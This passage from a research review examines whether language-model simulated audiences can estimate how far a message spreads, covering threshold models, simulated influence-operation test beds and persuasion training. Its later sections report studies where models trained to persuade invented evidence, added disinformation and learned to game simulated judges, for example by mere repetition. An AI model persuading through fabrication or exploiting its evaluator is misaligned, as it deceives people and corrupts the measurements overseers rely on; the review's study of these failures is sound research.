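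Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough. The people listened to songs and downloaded as many as they liked, while the models read lyrics and always assessed four. The people also favoured songs near the top of the page regardless of popularity, so the true gap in conformity may be wider. The study doesn't estimate thresholds, so nobody can put its results directly into a spreading simulation.

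Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, matched models to people more closely by building "digital twins" of 341 participants in an earlier experiment. The participants had rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and been given a chance to change their own. Twelve openly available models received each participant's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same steps, seeing the same ratings.

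People changed their ratings more when their peers' ratings were further from their own, with a correlation of about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, although the difference was statistically significant for only eight. The twelfth, Qwen3 4B, barely responded to peers. Larger models did not reliably match people better, since the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was closer to people than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The twins also predicted individuals poorly, because the changes in a twin's ratings correlated only weakly with those of the person it represented.

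More capable models may be poor substitutes for people who would believe a false rumour and pass it on. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, started out more sceptical of the statements than the participants did. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the false ones. This should be less of a problem for the blood bank's post because the post is true.

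### A check against 61 million Facebook users

A better test of a simulated audience is to give it a message whose effect on real people is already known. Bond and colleagues (2012) divided 61 million American Facebook users into three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. One group saw a reminder to vote and information about polling places. A second saw a similar message and profile pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. The third saw neither message.

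The reminder alone had no measurable effect. The version with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points among those who saw it, or about 60,000 votes, and produced roughly 280,000 more through their social connections. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that voting rose significantly again when the researchers repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. They had expected a weaker effect because voters in such elections already hear from many campaigns.

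In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) rebuilt the 2010 experiment with 20,000 synthetic users. They took the users' demographics from US census data and their connections from a Twitter network. Three versions of GPT-4.1 played the users, with the more capable versions representing people with more education or more demanding jobs. A simulated user who logged in saw up to five posts, could like or reply to them, and was asked to rate their likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. The reminder appeared just above that question. In the social version, it also gave the number of users planning to vote and named up to six of them whom the simulated user followed.

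The simulation correctly ranked the social message above the plain reminder. Turnout rose by 5.6 points when everyone saw the social message and by 1.2 points when everyone saw the reminder. The team also ran versions in which only some users saw a message, and compared those users with the rest. This gave a direct effect of 3.9 points for the social message, ten times the real effect. The other 1.7 of the 5.6 points came from users influencing one another.

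| | Direct effect on turnout | Votes gained through others for each direct vote | Total effect divided by direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 0.39 points | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Simulated users | 3.9 points | 0.4 | 1.4 |

So the simulated users responded far too strongly to the message itself and passed too little of its effect on to others. The second error matters more for a test of reach, and it is in the opposite direction from the one Hitz and colleagues warned about. Conformist people spread a message further only if they have enough chances to influence one another.

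The models account for only part of the difference. The simulated users saw the message repeatedly over 30 days, whereas the real ones saw it on a single day. Shirani and Bayati note that other kinds of contact with voters have raised turnout by about 1% to 10%. They also note that the simulated users had no distractions, which would make the direct effect too large, and couldn't talk face to face, which would make the spread too small.

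The instructions to the models also influenced the results. They gave users a fixed political stance, such as "rarely votes", and told the models to base the likelihood of voting on it, which would limit how much friends could change that likelihood. The designers also told the models that users were more likely to engage with posts their contacts had liked, which built part of the social influence into the simulation. On election day, the prompt included each user's last stated likelihood of voting, with an instruction to consider it. This would tend to make votes agree with intentions, yet Shirani and Bayati treat that agreement as a sign that intentions are a reliable guide.

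The original study is also famous, and the models' training data very probably included descriptions of it. Getting the direction right is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an unpublished experiment.

### Too much alike

A simulated audience with the right average reaction can still give a wrong estimate of a message's reach if its members are too similar. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) compared political personas played by language models with data on real people. The personas captured the broad differences between parties but not enough of the variety within each one, and they repeated ideological stereotypes. In 1,080 dialogues testing different styles of persuasion, the personas also changed their beliefs more than people do.

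Several other studies found a similar lack of variety. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Wu and colleagues reviewed studies of how much models' behaviour varies, and most found less variation than among people. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues modelled their artificial users on Twitter discussions of the 2022 Italian election. The artificial users' posts were coherent but varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones.

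In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people with thresholds on a bell curve, nearly everyone joins if the standard deviation is 13. If a simulated version has the same average threshold but a standard deviation of 11, only about two people join. A simulated audience with too little variety can therefore miss a cascade that would happen in the real one. Too much conformity can have the opposite effect, so an audience with both faults might match the real reach of one post by chance and get the next one wrong.

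Models can also vary too much. In Proma and colleagues' study, the initial ratings of all six reasoning models varied more than people's, with an average standard deviation of 1.50, compared with 1.25 for people. The other six models averaged 1.09. These figures measure variation in opinions, though, and a population with varied opinions might still have similar thresholds.

Models may also exaggerate differences between groups. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) compares simulated and real older adults deciding whether to adopt new technology for elderly care. It reports that greater trust changed the decision for 83.3% of the better-off simulated adults and 16.7% of the poorer ones. Among the real adults, the figures were 66.7% and 33.3%. Only 20 real people took part, so these percentages are very uncertain. But if the pattern holds, an AI campaign that targets particular groups would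 look more effective in a simulation than it is.

### One sentence in the prompt

A tester who uses language models instead of a threshold rule has to choose the wording of prompts rather than numbers. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much that wording can matter. They built a platform resembling Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, where a Qwen model with eight billion parameters played 558 artificial users based on real accounts. Each user could read a post, like it, repost it unchanged, or quote it with a comment. The team varied how many posts users saw and what the prompt said about other people's habits.

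The artificial users behaved in several ways that are consistent with theories of limited attention and social influence. They mostly read without responding, and they responded more to posts that were already popular. When they saw about 33 posts at a time instead of seven, their odds of responding to any one post fell by almost three-quarters. However, the team did not check these numbers against human behaviour.

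When the prompt gave no information about people's habits, the users reposted fewer than 0.2% of the posts they saw. When it said that reposting was typical, they reposted between 1.6% and 5.5%, at least eight times as many. Total sharing changed less, because quoting became less common. Omitting this information can also affect the results, because the model then falls back on its own defaults. Peng and colleagues suggest, for example, that a tendency to prefer longer answers may have led the model to quote posts instead of reposting them.

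The same change to a simulation's design can affect language models very differently. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes one that shifted the result by 76 percentage points with one leading model and by 1 point with another. A tester who tried only the second model would conclude that the simulation was robust.

Researchers can also vary how much chance enters the simulated audience's behaviour by changing the language model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of 0, a simulated Ana should always give the same answer to the same prompt, which makes her a deterministic node. At a higher temperature, she may share a post in one run and ignore it in the next. Hitz and colleagues got consistent results from GPT-3.5 at three temperatures, and Hashemi and colleagues found that moderately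 lowering the temperature did not make their simpler models herd less. But neither team matched the randomness to how inconsistent a real person is from one day to the next. U can depend heavily on how often people act against their thresholds, so guessing the temperature is unreliable.

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers check simulations of this kind. Their preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), concludes that the field has not adequately addressed whether its simulations match reality. Simulations with written rules have long had the same weakness, but they argue that language models may make it worse, because they are harder to interpret and their results are harder to reproduce. Anyone can read Watts's rule and see why Ana did not share a post.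 When a language model makes the decision, the reason lies somewhere in billions of numerical parameters, and the explanation the model gives may be wrong.

### Choosing which posts to test on people

Some evidence supports a more limited use of language models. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used models to predict the outcomes of 276 economics experiments in real settings, with 78% accuracy. Experiments involving social norms, ethnicity or ethical dilemmas were among the hardest to predict. Sharing a post in front of friends depends a good deal on social norms, so models could well predict it less accurately.

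The position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulated participants are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that richer descriptions of people and training on social science data could make them more widely useful. In a pilot, the blood bank might show 50 drafts to a simulated audience and then show the best three to people. A mistake at the first stage would make the blood bank lose a good draft, but it would not produce a false figure for U.

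Even this use depends on the simulated audience judging all the drafts by the same standard. When comparing a press officer's post with a language model's, the simulated readers may give higher ratings to text that resembles their own output. This would raise the numerator of U without changing the denominator. None of these studies tests for such a preference. A test could have people and models rate the same mixture of human and AI posts without being told who wrote them.

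Errors can also build up when members of the audience respond to one another. In Hashemi and colleagues' markets, every recommendation changed the counts that the next visitor saw, so a small excess of conformity grew with each choice. On a simulated platform where language models also write the posts and replies, the other models read one model's exaggerated reaction.

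## Simulated platforms on which language models spread messages

Three test beds published in 2026 simulate platforms with no real users. Language models play both the accounts that spread a message and the audience that receives it. Interpreting a result from any of these test beds requires knowing what a simulated person sees, what makes that person share a message or change their mind, what the researchers count, and what they compare it with.

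### A lone persuader

The smallest of the three comes from *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). The researchers took five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts, kept only who followed whom, and replaced every account with a language model. The most-followed account became the persuader. It argued for a policy statement, such as a ban on selling new petrol cars by 2035, and its own belief never changed. In half of the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. The researchers ran both settings twice for each combination of network, statement and one of four models, using 55 statements, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

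In each round, every other agent sees a feed of up to ten posts, with up to ten recent replies to each. The candidates for the feed are all posts by accounts the agent follows, plus posts by anyone else, each included with a 30% chance. The agent can then post, comment, repost, like, follow someone or do nothing. Afterwards it rates its agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers turn the probabilities of the seven answers into a belief score between 0 and 1.

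The researchers mainly counted the share of agents whose scores rose by at least 0.10 over the ten rounds. This measures changes of mind instead of reach, so an agent that reposts the persuader in every round but keeps the same score doesn't count. For comparison, they asked each model the same question with no persona, feed or network. They did not run the same networks without a persuader, so the design has no matched baseline.

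With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved toward its position, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two rival persuaders, a larger share of agents moved toward the first persuader in the densest network (49% to 68%) than in the others (37% to 55%).

### Why the densest network was different

The first result looks like the upper edge of Watts's cascade window, where people have so many neighbours that any one of them has little influence. Agents in the densest network follow about 19 accounts each, and those in the other networks follow an average of between 2 and 11.

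Language models can respond in the way Watts's model requires. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small model how many of its contacts had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post. With 20 contacts, the model became more likely than not to share only after about six of them had. A single sharer among the 20 had almost no effect.

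However, Watts's edge concerns chains of people, and this persuader hardly needed a chain. It was the most-followed account in the densest network, and at least 19 of the other 29 agents followed it directly. Watts's model also doesn't explain why adding an opponent would help the first persuader.

The researchers suggest that in a dense network other agents' posts drown out a lone persuader, whereas with two persuaders the same links reinforce whichever side takes the lead. The feed shows only ten posts, which could crowd out the persuader's. If every agent posted equally often, posts from about 22 accounts would compete for the ten places in the densest network. The largest network is much less dense, but posts from about 20 accounts would compete there because the feed also draws on accounts an agent doesn't follow. If crowding is the cause, the two networks should behave alike. The published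 averages can't confirm this because they combine the largest network with the three sparsest. The persuader also acts first in each round, so its new posts are the freshest when everyone else looks, and the ranking favours fresh posts.

The starting scores offer a simpler explanation. In the runs with one persuader, the researchers gave each agent a starting score between 0.1 and 0.9, based on its closeness to the persuader in the network. In the densest network, nearly every agent therefore agreed with the statement from the start and had less room to rise. An agent that started at 0.9 had to reach 1 to count. With two persuaders, the starting score depended on which one was closer, so most agents began near the middle and had room to move.

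Low starting scores may also have inflated the rises in the sparser networks. An agent with a score of 0.1 was told that it had no strong opinion, and it would probably answer near the middle of the scale even if nobody tried to persuade it. The paper mentions a belief check before the first round but appears to count rises from the assigned scores. If so, it would have counted some of these shifts as persuasion. In a smaller test on four statements, average scores with one persuader rose by only about 0.05 between the first round and the tenth.

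The density result is therefore weak evidence for either Watts's edge or crowded feeds, and it comes from only one dense network. A better test would give every agent the same starting score and vary the length of the feed within one network. If a longer feed removed the difference, crowding would be the likely cause.

### Direct and relayed influence

The test bed also records how each message reached each agent. An exposure is direct when the agent reads something the persuader wrote, and relayed when it reads the persuader's message after another agent on the persuader's side has passed it on. The researchers estimated how much an agent's score changed with each additional exposure of either kind.

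With two persuaders, each direct exposure to the first was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each direct exposure to the second with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. An agent had about 50 direct exposures to each persuader in a run. The researchers estimate that these add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. Relayed messages from the second persuader added a fall of only 0.015 to 0.053. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which a relayed message from the second persuader had about as much effect as a direct one. Relayed messages from the first persuader had smaller effects, which were not always in its favour.

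These are associations, because an agent's own follows and comments affect what it sees later. The direct effects stayed in the same direction when the researchers controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous score. The relayed effect of the second persuader lost statistical significance under some of these controls but became significant again when the researchers added the previous score.

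With one persuader, neither kind of exposure reliably predicted a change in score. Yet 69% to 83% of agents moved toward the persuader, which is hard to reconcile with that result unless much of the movement had another cause. Runs without a persuader would show how much agents move anyway.

For a test of reach, how often agents pass a message on matters more. When GPT-4o agents saw the lone persuader's content directly, reposts fell from 13% to 5% of their actions, while comments rose from 43% to 49%.

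The models' own opinions also affected their final beliefs. With two persuaders, average scores ended close to the answers the models had given without a network. The result of a contest between two posts about blood donation could likewise depend mostly on the model's existing opinion of giving blood.

### Lift against a matched baseline

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test bed, and it does have a matched baseline. Its main experiments have 10,000 simulated civilians, who form the audience, and 1,000 operators, which are accounts working for a campaign. The language model Gemma 4 31B controls both. Civilians see posts through the platform's feed, search and recommendations, and the model chooses each civilian's next action based on those posts and a description of that person.

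Each civilian's belief is a number from 0 to 10, such as their trust in public institutions. The model playing the civilian doesn't decide whether this number changes. Instead, when the civilian encounters a post, the language model acts as a judge and rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, along with its confidence in the reading. If the post passes certain minimum conditions, a fixed formula changes the civilian's number by

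Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

p is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how readily this civilian changes. The weight r shrinks when the same post appears again. λ is an update rate the researchers choose for the topic, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence.

Suppose Ana's willingness to give blood is 6. She sees a post with a persuasiveness of 0.5 from a source she trusts at 0.8, the judge's confidence is 0.5, λ is 0.1, and the other factors are 1. Her willingness rises by 0.02. If she sees the post again and r has fallen to 0.5, it rises by another 0.01. In a threshold model, the third share Ana sees may make her act, but under this formula seeing the same post again never has more effect than the previous time.

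The main outcome is *directional lift*, which is how much further the average belief moves in the campaign's direction than it does without the campaign:

L = q · [(x̄_T − x̄_0) with the campaign − (x̄_T − x̄_0) in the baseline]

x̄_0 and x̄_T are the civilians' average belief at the start and end, and q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the belief and −1 if it aims to lower it. If average trust fell by 0.10 in the baseline and by 0.44 under a campaign against it, L would be 0.34. The baseline run has the same civilians, platform and formula but no operators.

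Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs for each of two designs. They correctly treated each pair as one observation, because civilians in the same run affect one another. In the first design, one campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, with lifts of 0.132 and 0.130. In the second, a campaign tried to lower trust in public institutions, with a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant and amounted to between 1.3% and 3.4% of the scale.

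The lift L is a difference in belief, whereas the uplift U is a ratio of reach. U can't be calculated for the operators' reach from these pairs, because the baseline has no operators and the denominator would be zero. Because the baseline has no campaign at all, L also can't separate the effect of the AI's writing from that of 1,000 extra accounts.

### Equal reach, unequal lift

In both designs, about 49.4% of civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator, yet the lift for public institutions was about two and a half times as large as the other two. Comparing the campaigns by reach alone would miss this difference, and inferring reach from changes in belief would wrongly suggest that one had spread much further.

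The records help explain the gap. The platform processed about 495,000 exposures for each belief in the first design and 597,000 in the second. The formula changed a civilian's belief after 29.3% of exposures on insects, 33.5% on Russia and 90.4% on public institutions, where the average change was also larger. A count of people contacted at least once omits the number of exposures, how often they changed a belief and by how much. The count also varied very little between runs, which suggests it depended mainly on the number of accounts and how the platform showed their posts.

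The designs differ in topic, direction and number of aims, and λ can also differ between topics, so the comparison doesn't show that the posts about institutions were better written.

Civilians seldom passed the campaigns' messages on. Olejnik and colleagues report average relay activity of 0.154 in the first design, with wide variation between runs, and 0.002 in the second. The campaign in the second design had the larger lift despite less relaying, so much of its contact may have come directly from the operators, who numbered one for every ten civilians. However, civilian-mediated reach, a separate measure, was about 9,300 in the first design and 9,400 in the second. These figures appear to be counts of civilians, and the paper does not explain how they are consistent with so little relaying. Depending on the measure, the campaigns reached half of the population or nearly all of it.

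Civilians' own posts are another sign of spread. By the end, 42.6% of their measured posts in the second design concerned public institutions. In the first, 2.9% concerned trust in Russia and 1.0% concerned eating insects, although the two lifts were almost identical. The researchers did not count such posts in the baseline runs, so we can't tell how much of the talk about institutions would have happened anyway.

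Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. This is because doubling λ in the formula would double every change in belief and roughly double the lift, even with the same posts and audience. They also note that nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human ones, and that other language models might produce different campaigns. The lifts can still show whether changing one part of the simulation matters when the rest stays fixed.

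### Exposure and belief counted separately

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) measures both reach and belief change in networks of 1,000 simulated agents, who see posts and replies from the accounts they follow. A campaign controls between 4% and 45% of the accounts, or none in the baseline runs. The team ran each setting five times.

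Reach is the share of ordinary agents who read at least one message from a controlled account. To measure belief, the team gave a language model an agent's description and the posts the agent had read, then asked it five questions about a claim, before the campaign and at four points during it. The team tested three kinds of campaign.

| Campaign's aim | Reach | Agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
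| Introduce a new claim | Low and variable with few accounts, above 80% when the campaign controlled 30% | Fell in the baseline; small campaigns slowed the fall and large ones produced a rise |
| Support an existing claim | Usually above 80%, even with 4% | Rose in the baseline; the campaign added little |
| Oppose an existing claim | Above 90% in four of the five runs with 4% | Rose in the baseline; the campaign turned this into a fall |

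Campaigns supporting an existing claim therefore reached widely but added little persuasion, while those opposing one both reached widely and persuaded. Without the baseline runs, a small campaign for a new claim would seem to have backfired, because agreement fell, and a campaign for an existing claim would get credit for a rise in agreement that mostly would have happened anyway. Each kind of campaign had its own topic, so the topics may account for some of the differences.

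In this test bed, a message can reach many agents without anyone passing it on. *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying simulator, whose networks have 1,000 agents with about ten links each. If each agent follows ten accounts at random and a campaign controls 30% of all accounts, about 97% of agents will follow at least one campaign account. If the campaign controls 4%, about 34% will. The second and third campaigns controlled 4% and reached a far larger share of agents than that, so their reach also depended on where their messages appeared.

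The simulator's rule for sharing is a bigger problem for measuring an AI's effect. Each agent's next action, such as reading, liking or sharing, comes from a table of probabilities based on the agent's type, personality and previous action. The language model writes the posts but doesn't choose the actions. Neither a post's quality nor the number of contacts who have shared it affects how likely an agent is to share it. If a tester replaced the press officer's wording with an AI's and changed nothing else, U would average 1, however good the AI's post was.

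The belief measure also has a weakness. Buitrago López and colleagues' final score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the size of the difference between two sets of proportions but not its direction. Before calculating it, they rescale the five answers, which for this measure normally means making them add up to 1. If all five answers rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the rescaled answers would be the same before and after, and the score would be zero. The average levels of agreement in the table avoid this problem, but their baseline is unclear. The team assesses only agents whom the campaign has reached, the baseline has no such agents, and the paper doesn't say which agents stand in for them.

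### What takes the place of the threshold

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a central design question in these simulations is how much behaviour to leave to language models and how much to fix with rules. The three test beds divide behaviour between models and rules differently, and none gives its agents an explicit threshold.

| Test bed | What decides whether an agent shares | What decides whether its belief changes |
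|---|---|---|
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | A language model reading a feed | A language model answering a question |
| Olejnik and colleagues | A language model reading a feed | A formula using a language model's ratings |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | Fixed probabilities | A language model answering questions |

When a language model decides how simulated users respond, a post's content can affect the outcome. But without explicit thresholds, a tester can't calculate a branching number and has to run many simulations to find out how close the audience is to a tipping point. A scoring formula is easier to inspect and lets a tester trace any change in belief to its causes, but its designers have already decided how much trust and repetition count.

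Baumann and Starnini show that the threshold can be recovered from a language model, at least in a simple case. They asked the model about each of four political posts 200 times for every combination of m, the number of contacts who had shared the post, and k, the total number of contacts. This gave f(m, k), the chance of sharing on a single occasion. An agent in their networks reconsiders whenever more of its contacts share, so its chance of having shared by the time m of them have is

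F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) · (1 − f(2, k)) · … · (1 − f(m, k))

If an agent's chances of sharing a message are 10%, 20% and 50% after the first, second and third contact, it has a 64% chance of having shared it by the third. The agent behaves as if it had drawn a hidden threshold at random before the cascade began, much like the people in Kempe and colleagues' model.

Baumann and Starnini put these measurements into Gleeson and Cahalane's equations for cascade size. The predictions matched full simulations with 1,000 language-model agents well, including roughly how many seeds a post needed to spread widely. In a random network with an average degree of five, between 5.9% and 20.6% of agents had to be seeds for a post to reach half of the network, depending on the post. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the model shared the one supporting gun ownership 82% of the time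 and each of the others at most 23% of the time. These results come much closer to a test of reach than a belief score does, because they connect a post's content to the number of agents who share it.

The hidden thresholds changed with the number of contacts the model had, whether measured as counts or as fractions. The model almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had, but it shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A tester who measured the response at one number of contacts and applied it to everyone could be badly wrong. In networks with large hubs, predictions of reach were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points even when the response was averaged over all the numbers of contacts in the network.

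The method works because these agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers. The prompt also instructed them to try to maximise engagement, which may have made them unusually likely to follow a crowd. An agent that reads a feed full of arguments responds to far more than two numbers, and the tester would need to measure how each important factor affects its response.

Simulations with language models can also show whether agents drop out after joining in, which Watts's model assumes they never do. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured separately how readily an agent adopts a claim and how readily it gives the claim up. They then added permanent supporters to a network of 30 agents until everyone agreed. Agreement remained complete after they had removed all the permanent supporters. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a claim and the pressure needed to keep it was widest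 for the least plausible claims. In another experiment, most agents adopted a claim in some runs and few did in others, although the conditions were the same, so the two to five repetitions in the smaller test beds may be too few near a tipping point.

None of the three test beds compares its campaigns with records of how real messages spread. To make such a comparison for a simulator built on language models, *MIDSim* (2026) assembles records from Weibo, RedNote and Twitter, along with users' profiles, past posts and social connections.

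## Training a model to win over a simulated audience

The blood bank can show a finished post to a simulated audience and record the score. It can also use the score to train the language model that wrote the post, so that later posts score higher. Errors in the simulated audience then do more harm, because they affect what the model writes as well as how its posts are scored.

Suppose the model writes 100 drafts whose true appeal varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of one point. The errors average zero across all drafts, but the simulator probably overrates the draft with the highest score. On average, that draft scores about 3.5 points above the typical draft, and only half of the difference comes from greater appeal. Training increases the overrating, because the model learns what the high-scoring drafts have in common,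 including whatever misled the simulator, and puts more of it into later drafts. If the press officer never sees the simulator's scores, this error raises only the numerator of the uplift U.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 personas. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts, and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

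In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two versions of a message, the audience votes, and the researchers train the model on the version the majority preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two versions. Each trained model then competed with the original model on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, which won slightly more often on average than rejection fine-tuning. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (the other tasks).

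| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Approval and flagged messages both rose in five of the six rows. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also became more common.

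The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. A 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts means an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. A 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three extra pitches. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

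The checker counted a message as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The checker would miss a false claim without a number, so the counts are a poor measure of the overall amount of false content.

The harms also depended on the audience. The two example personas in El and Zou's paper are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When the researchers replaced the biographies with plain demographic profiles, training still increased approval, misrepresentation and populism. But disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

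El and Zou checked one result on people. For 49 products, participants chose between pitches that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that a model can learn something real from a simulated audience. It is weaker than the reported p-value suggests, because the statistical test treats every choice as independent, although each participant judged about 25 pairs and about 19 people judged each pair. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or the social media posts on people. No one in these experiments, real or simulated, saw other people's choices or passed a message on, so a win rate of 57.5% measures approval and doesn't show how far a message would spread.

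### A prosecutor who invents evidence

No direct replication seems to exist, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect in a different setting. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The models were rewarded mainly for raising a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds of argument. When the juror began at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

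The tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief included misrepresentation, false evidence and pressure, but also logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics. Telling the models which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but they soon went back to the unacceptable ones as training continued. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but barely changed how they argued.

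The uplift, U, from a model trained to win over a simulated audience may come partly from false claims. If the press officer has to keep to the facts and the model doesn't, U will reflect the difference in rules as well as the difference between the writers, so a tester should report the number of false claims alongside U.

### Learning the judge

A model can also stay truthful and still learn something that works only on the simulator. Hitz and colleagues found that language models can give friends' endorsements far more weight than people do. Suppose 10% of readers share the press officer's post, both in the simulation and in the town. One AI draft explains what happens to a pint of donated blood, and 14% of readers share it in both places. Another draft stresses, truthfully, that thousands of local people have already booked, and 18% share it in the simulation but only 12% in the town.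 If we count only these direct shares, the popularity draft has an uplift of 1.8 in the simulation but 1.2 in the town. Training on the simulated score would teach the model to stress popularity and drop the explanation, which works better on people.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found a cruder weakness in simulated audiences, which is that repetition alone can persuade them. They had five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, try to persuade simulated people, and compared them with a simple program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. When the simulated person was a language model given only a prompt, the program came second of the six persuaders. When the model also had a map of related beliefs, the program came first. In one case, repetition moved a simulated person's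 belief about internet censorship by 89 points on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. A persuader trained against such an audience could learn to repeat its claim instead of arguing. The researchers did not try the program on people, so treating this result as a flaw in the simulation assumes, reasonably, that repetition alone would persuade few of them.

The prosecutors' language may be another sign of this problem. Wei and colleagues report that after training, the prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". That is an odd thing to say to a juror, but it might well work on a language model that is about to state a probability.

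### Judges built on human data

Moore and colleagues tried to build a more realistic simulated audience. They first had people talk with GPT-5 about a claim and rate their agreement after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a good deal early on and then moved partway back. In the new simulator, a language model splits each message into points and identifies which of a person's related beliefs each point concerns. A formula adjusts those beliefs, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

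GPT-5.4 then read conversations with people and with simulators, including the belief ratings, and scored how human each target seemed from 0 to 100. The belief-tracking target averaged 81.3, real people 80.0, the plainly prompted model 64.7, and the prompted model with the map of beliefs 64.2. The belief-tracking target's slight lead over real people shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart, and GPT-5.4 may miss some differences between them.

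A harder test compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who started from similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief-tracking target and 0.145 for both prompted models. The test covered only one claim, and the researchers call the result a pilot signal. The belief-tracking target clearly resists repetition better, but there is only weak evidence that it predicts people better.

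In a master's thesis at Leuphana University, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, Burmester (2026) trained a judge model on 46,846 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view. In new discussions with at least one successful reply, the judge ranked a successful reply first 38.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The training target gave 60% of its weight to the marks and 40% to upvotes, so the judge's rankings also partly reflect what onlookers liked.

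In its most confident mistakes, the judge often rated long, analytic replies above short, direct ones. In a discussion of whether Russia is a serious threat to the West, it rated several paragraphs of geopolitics above the reply that had worked, a single sentence about Putin's ability to destroy the United States. A model trained against this judge might learn to write essays when the task is an 80-word post. When Burmester put the judge into a simulated network, bots that posed as scientific authorities shifted opinion fastest and emotional bots did worst, though the differences were not statistically significant. Burmester attributes the pattern partly to the forum's preference for analytic argument.

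Both judges measure changes of mind. A judge of reach would have to learn from records of what people pass on.

### Audiences the model has not met

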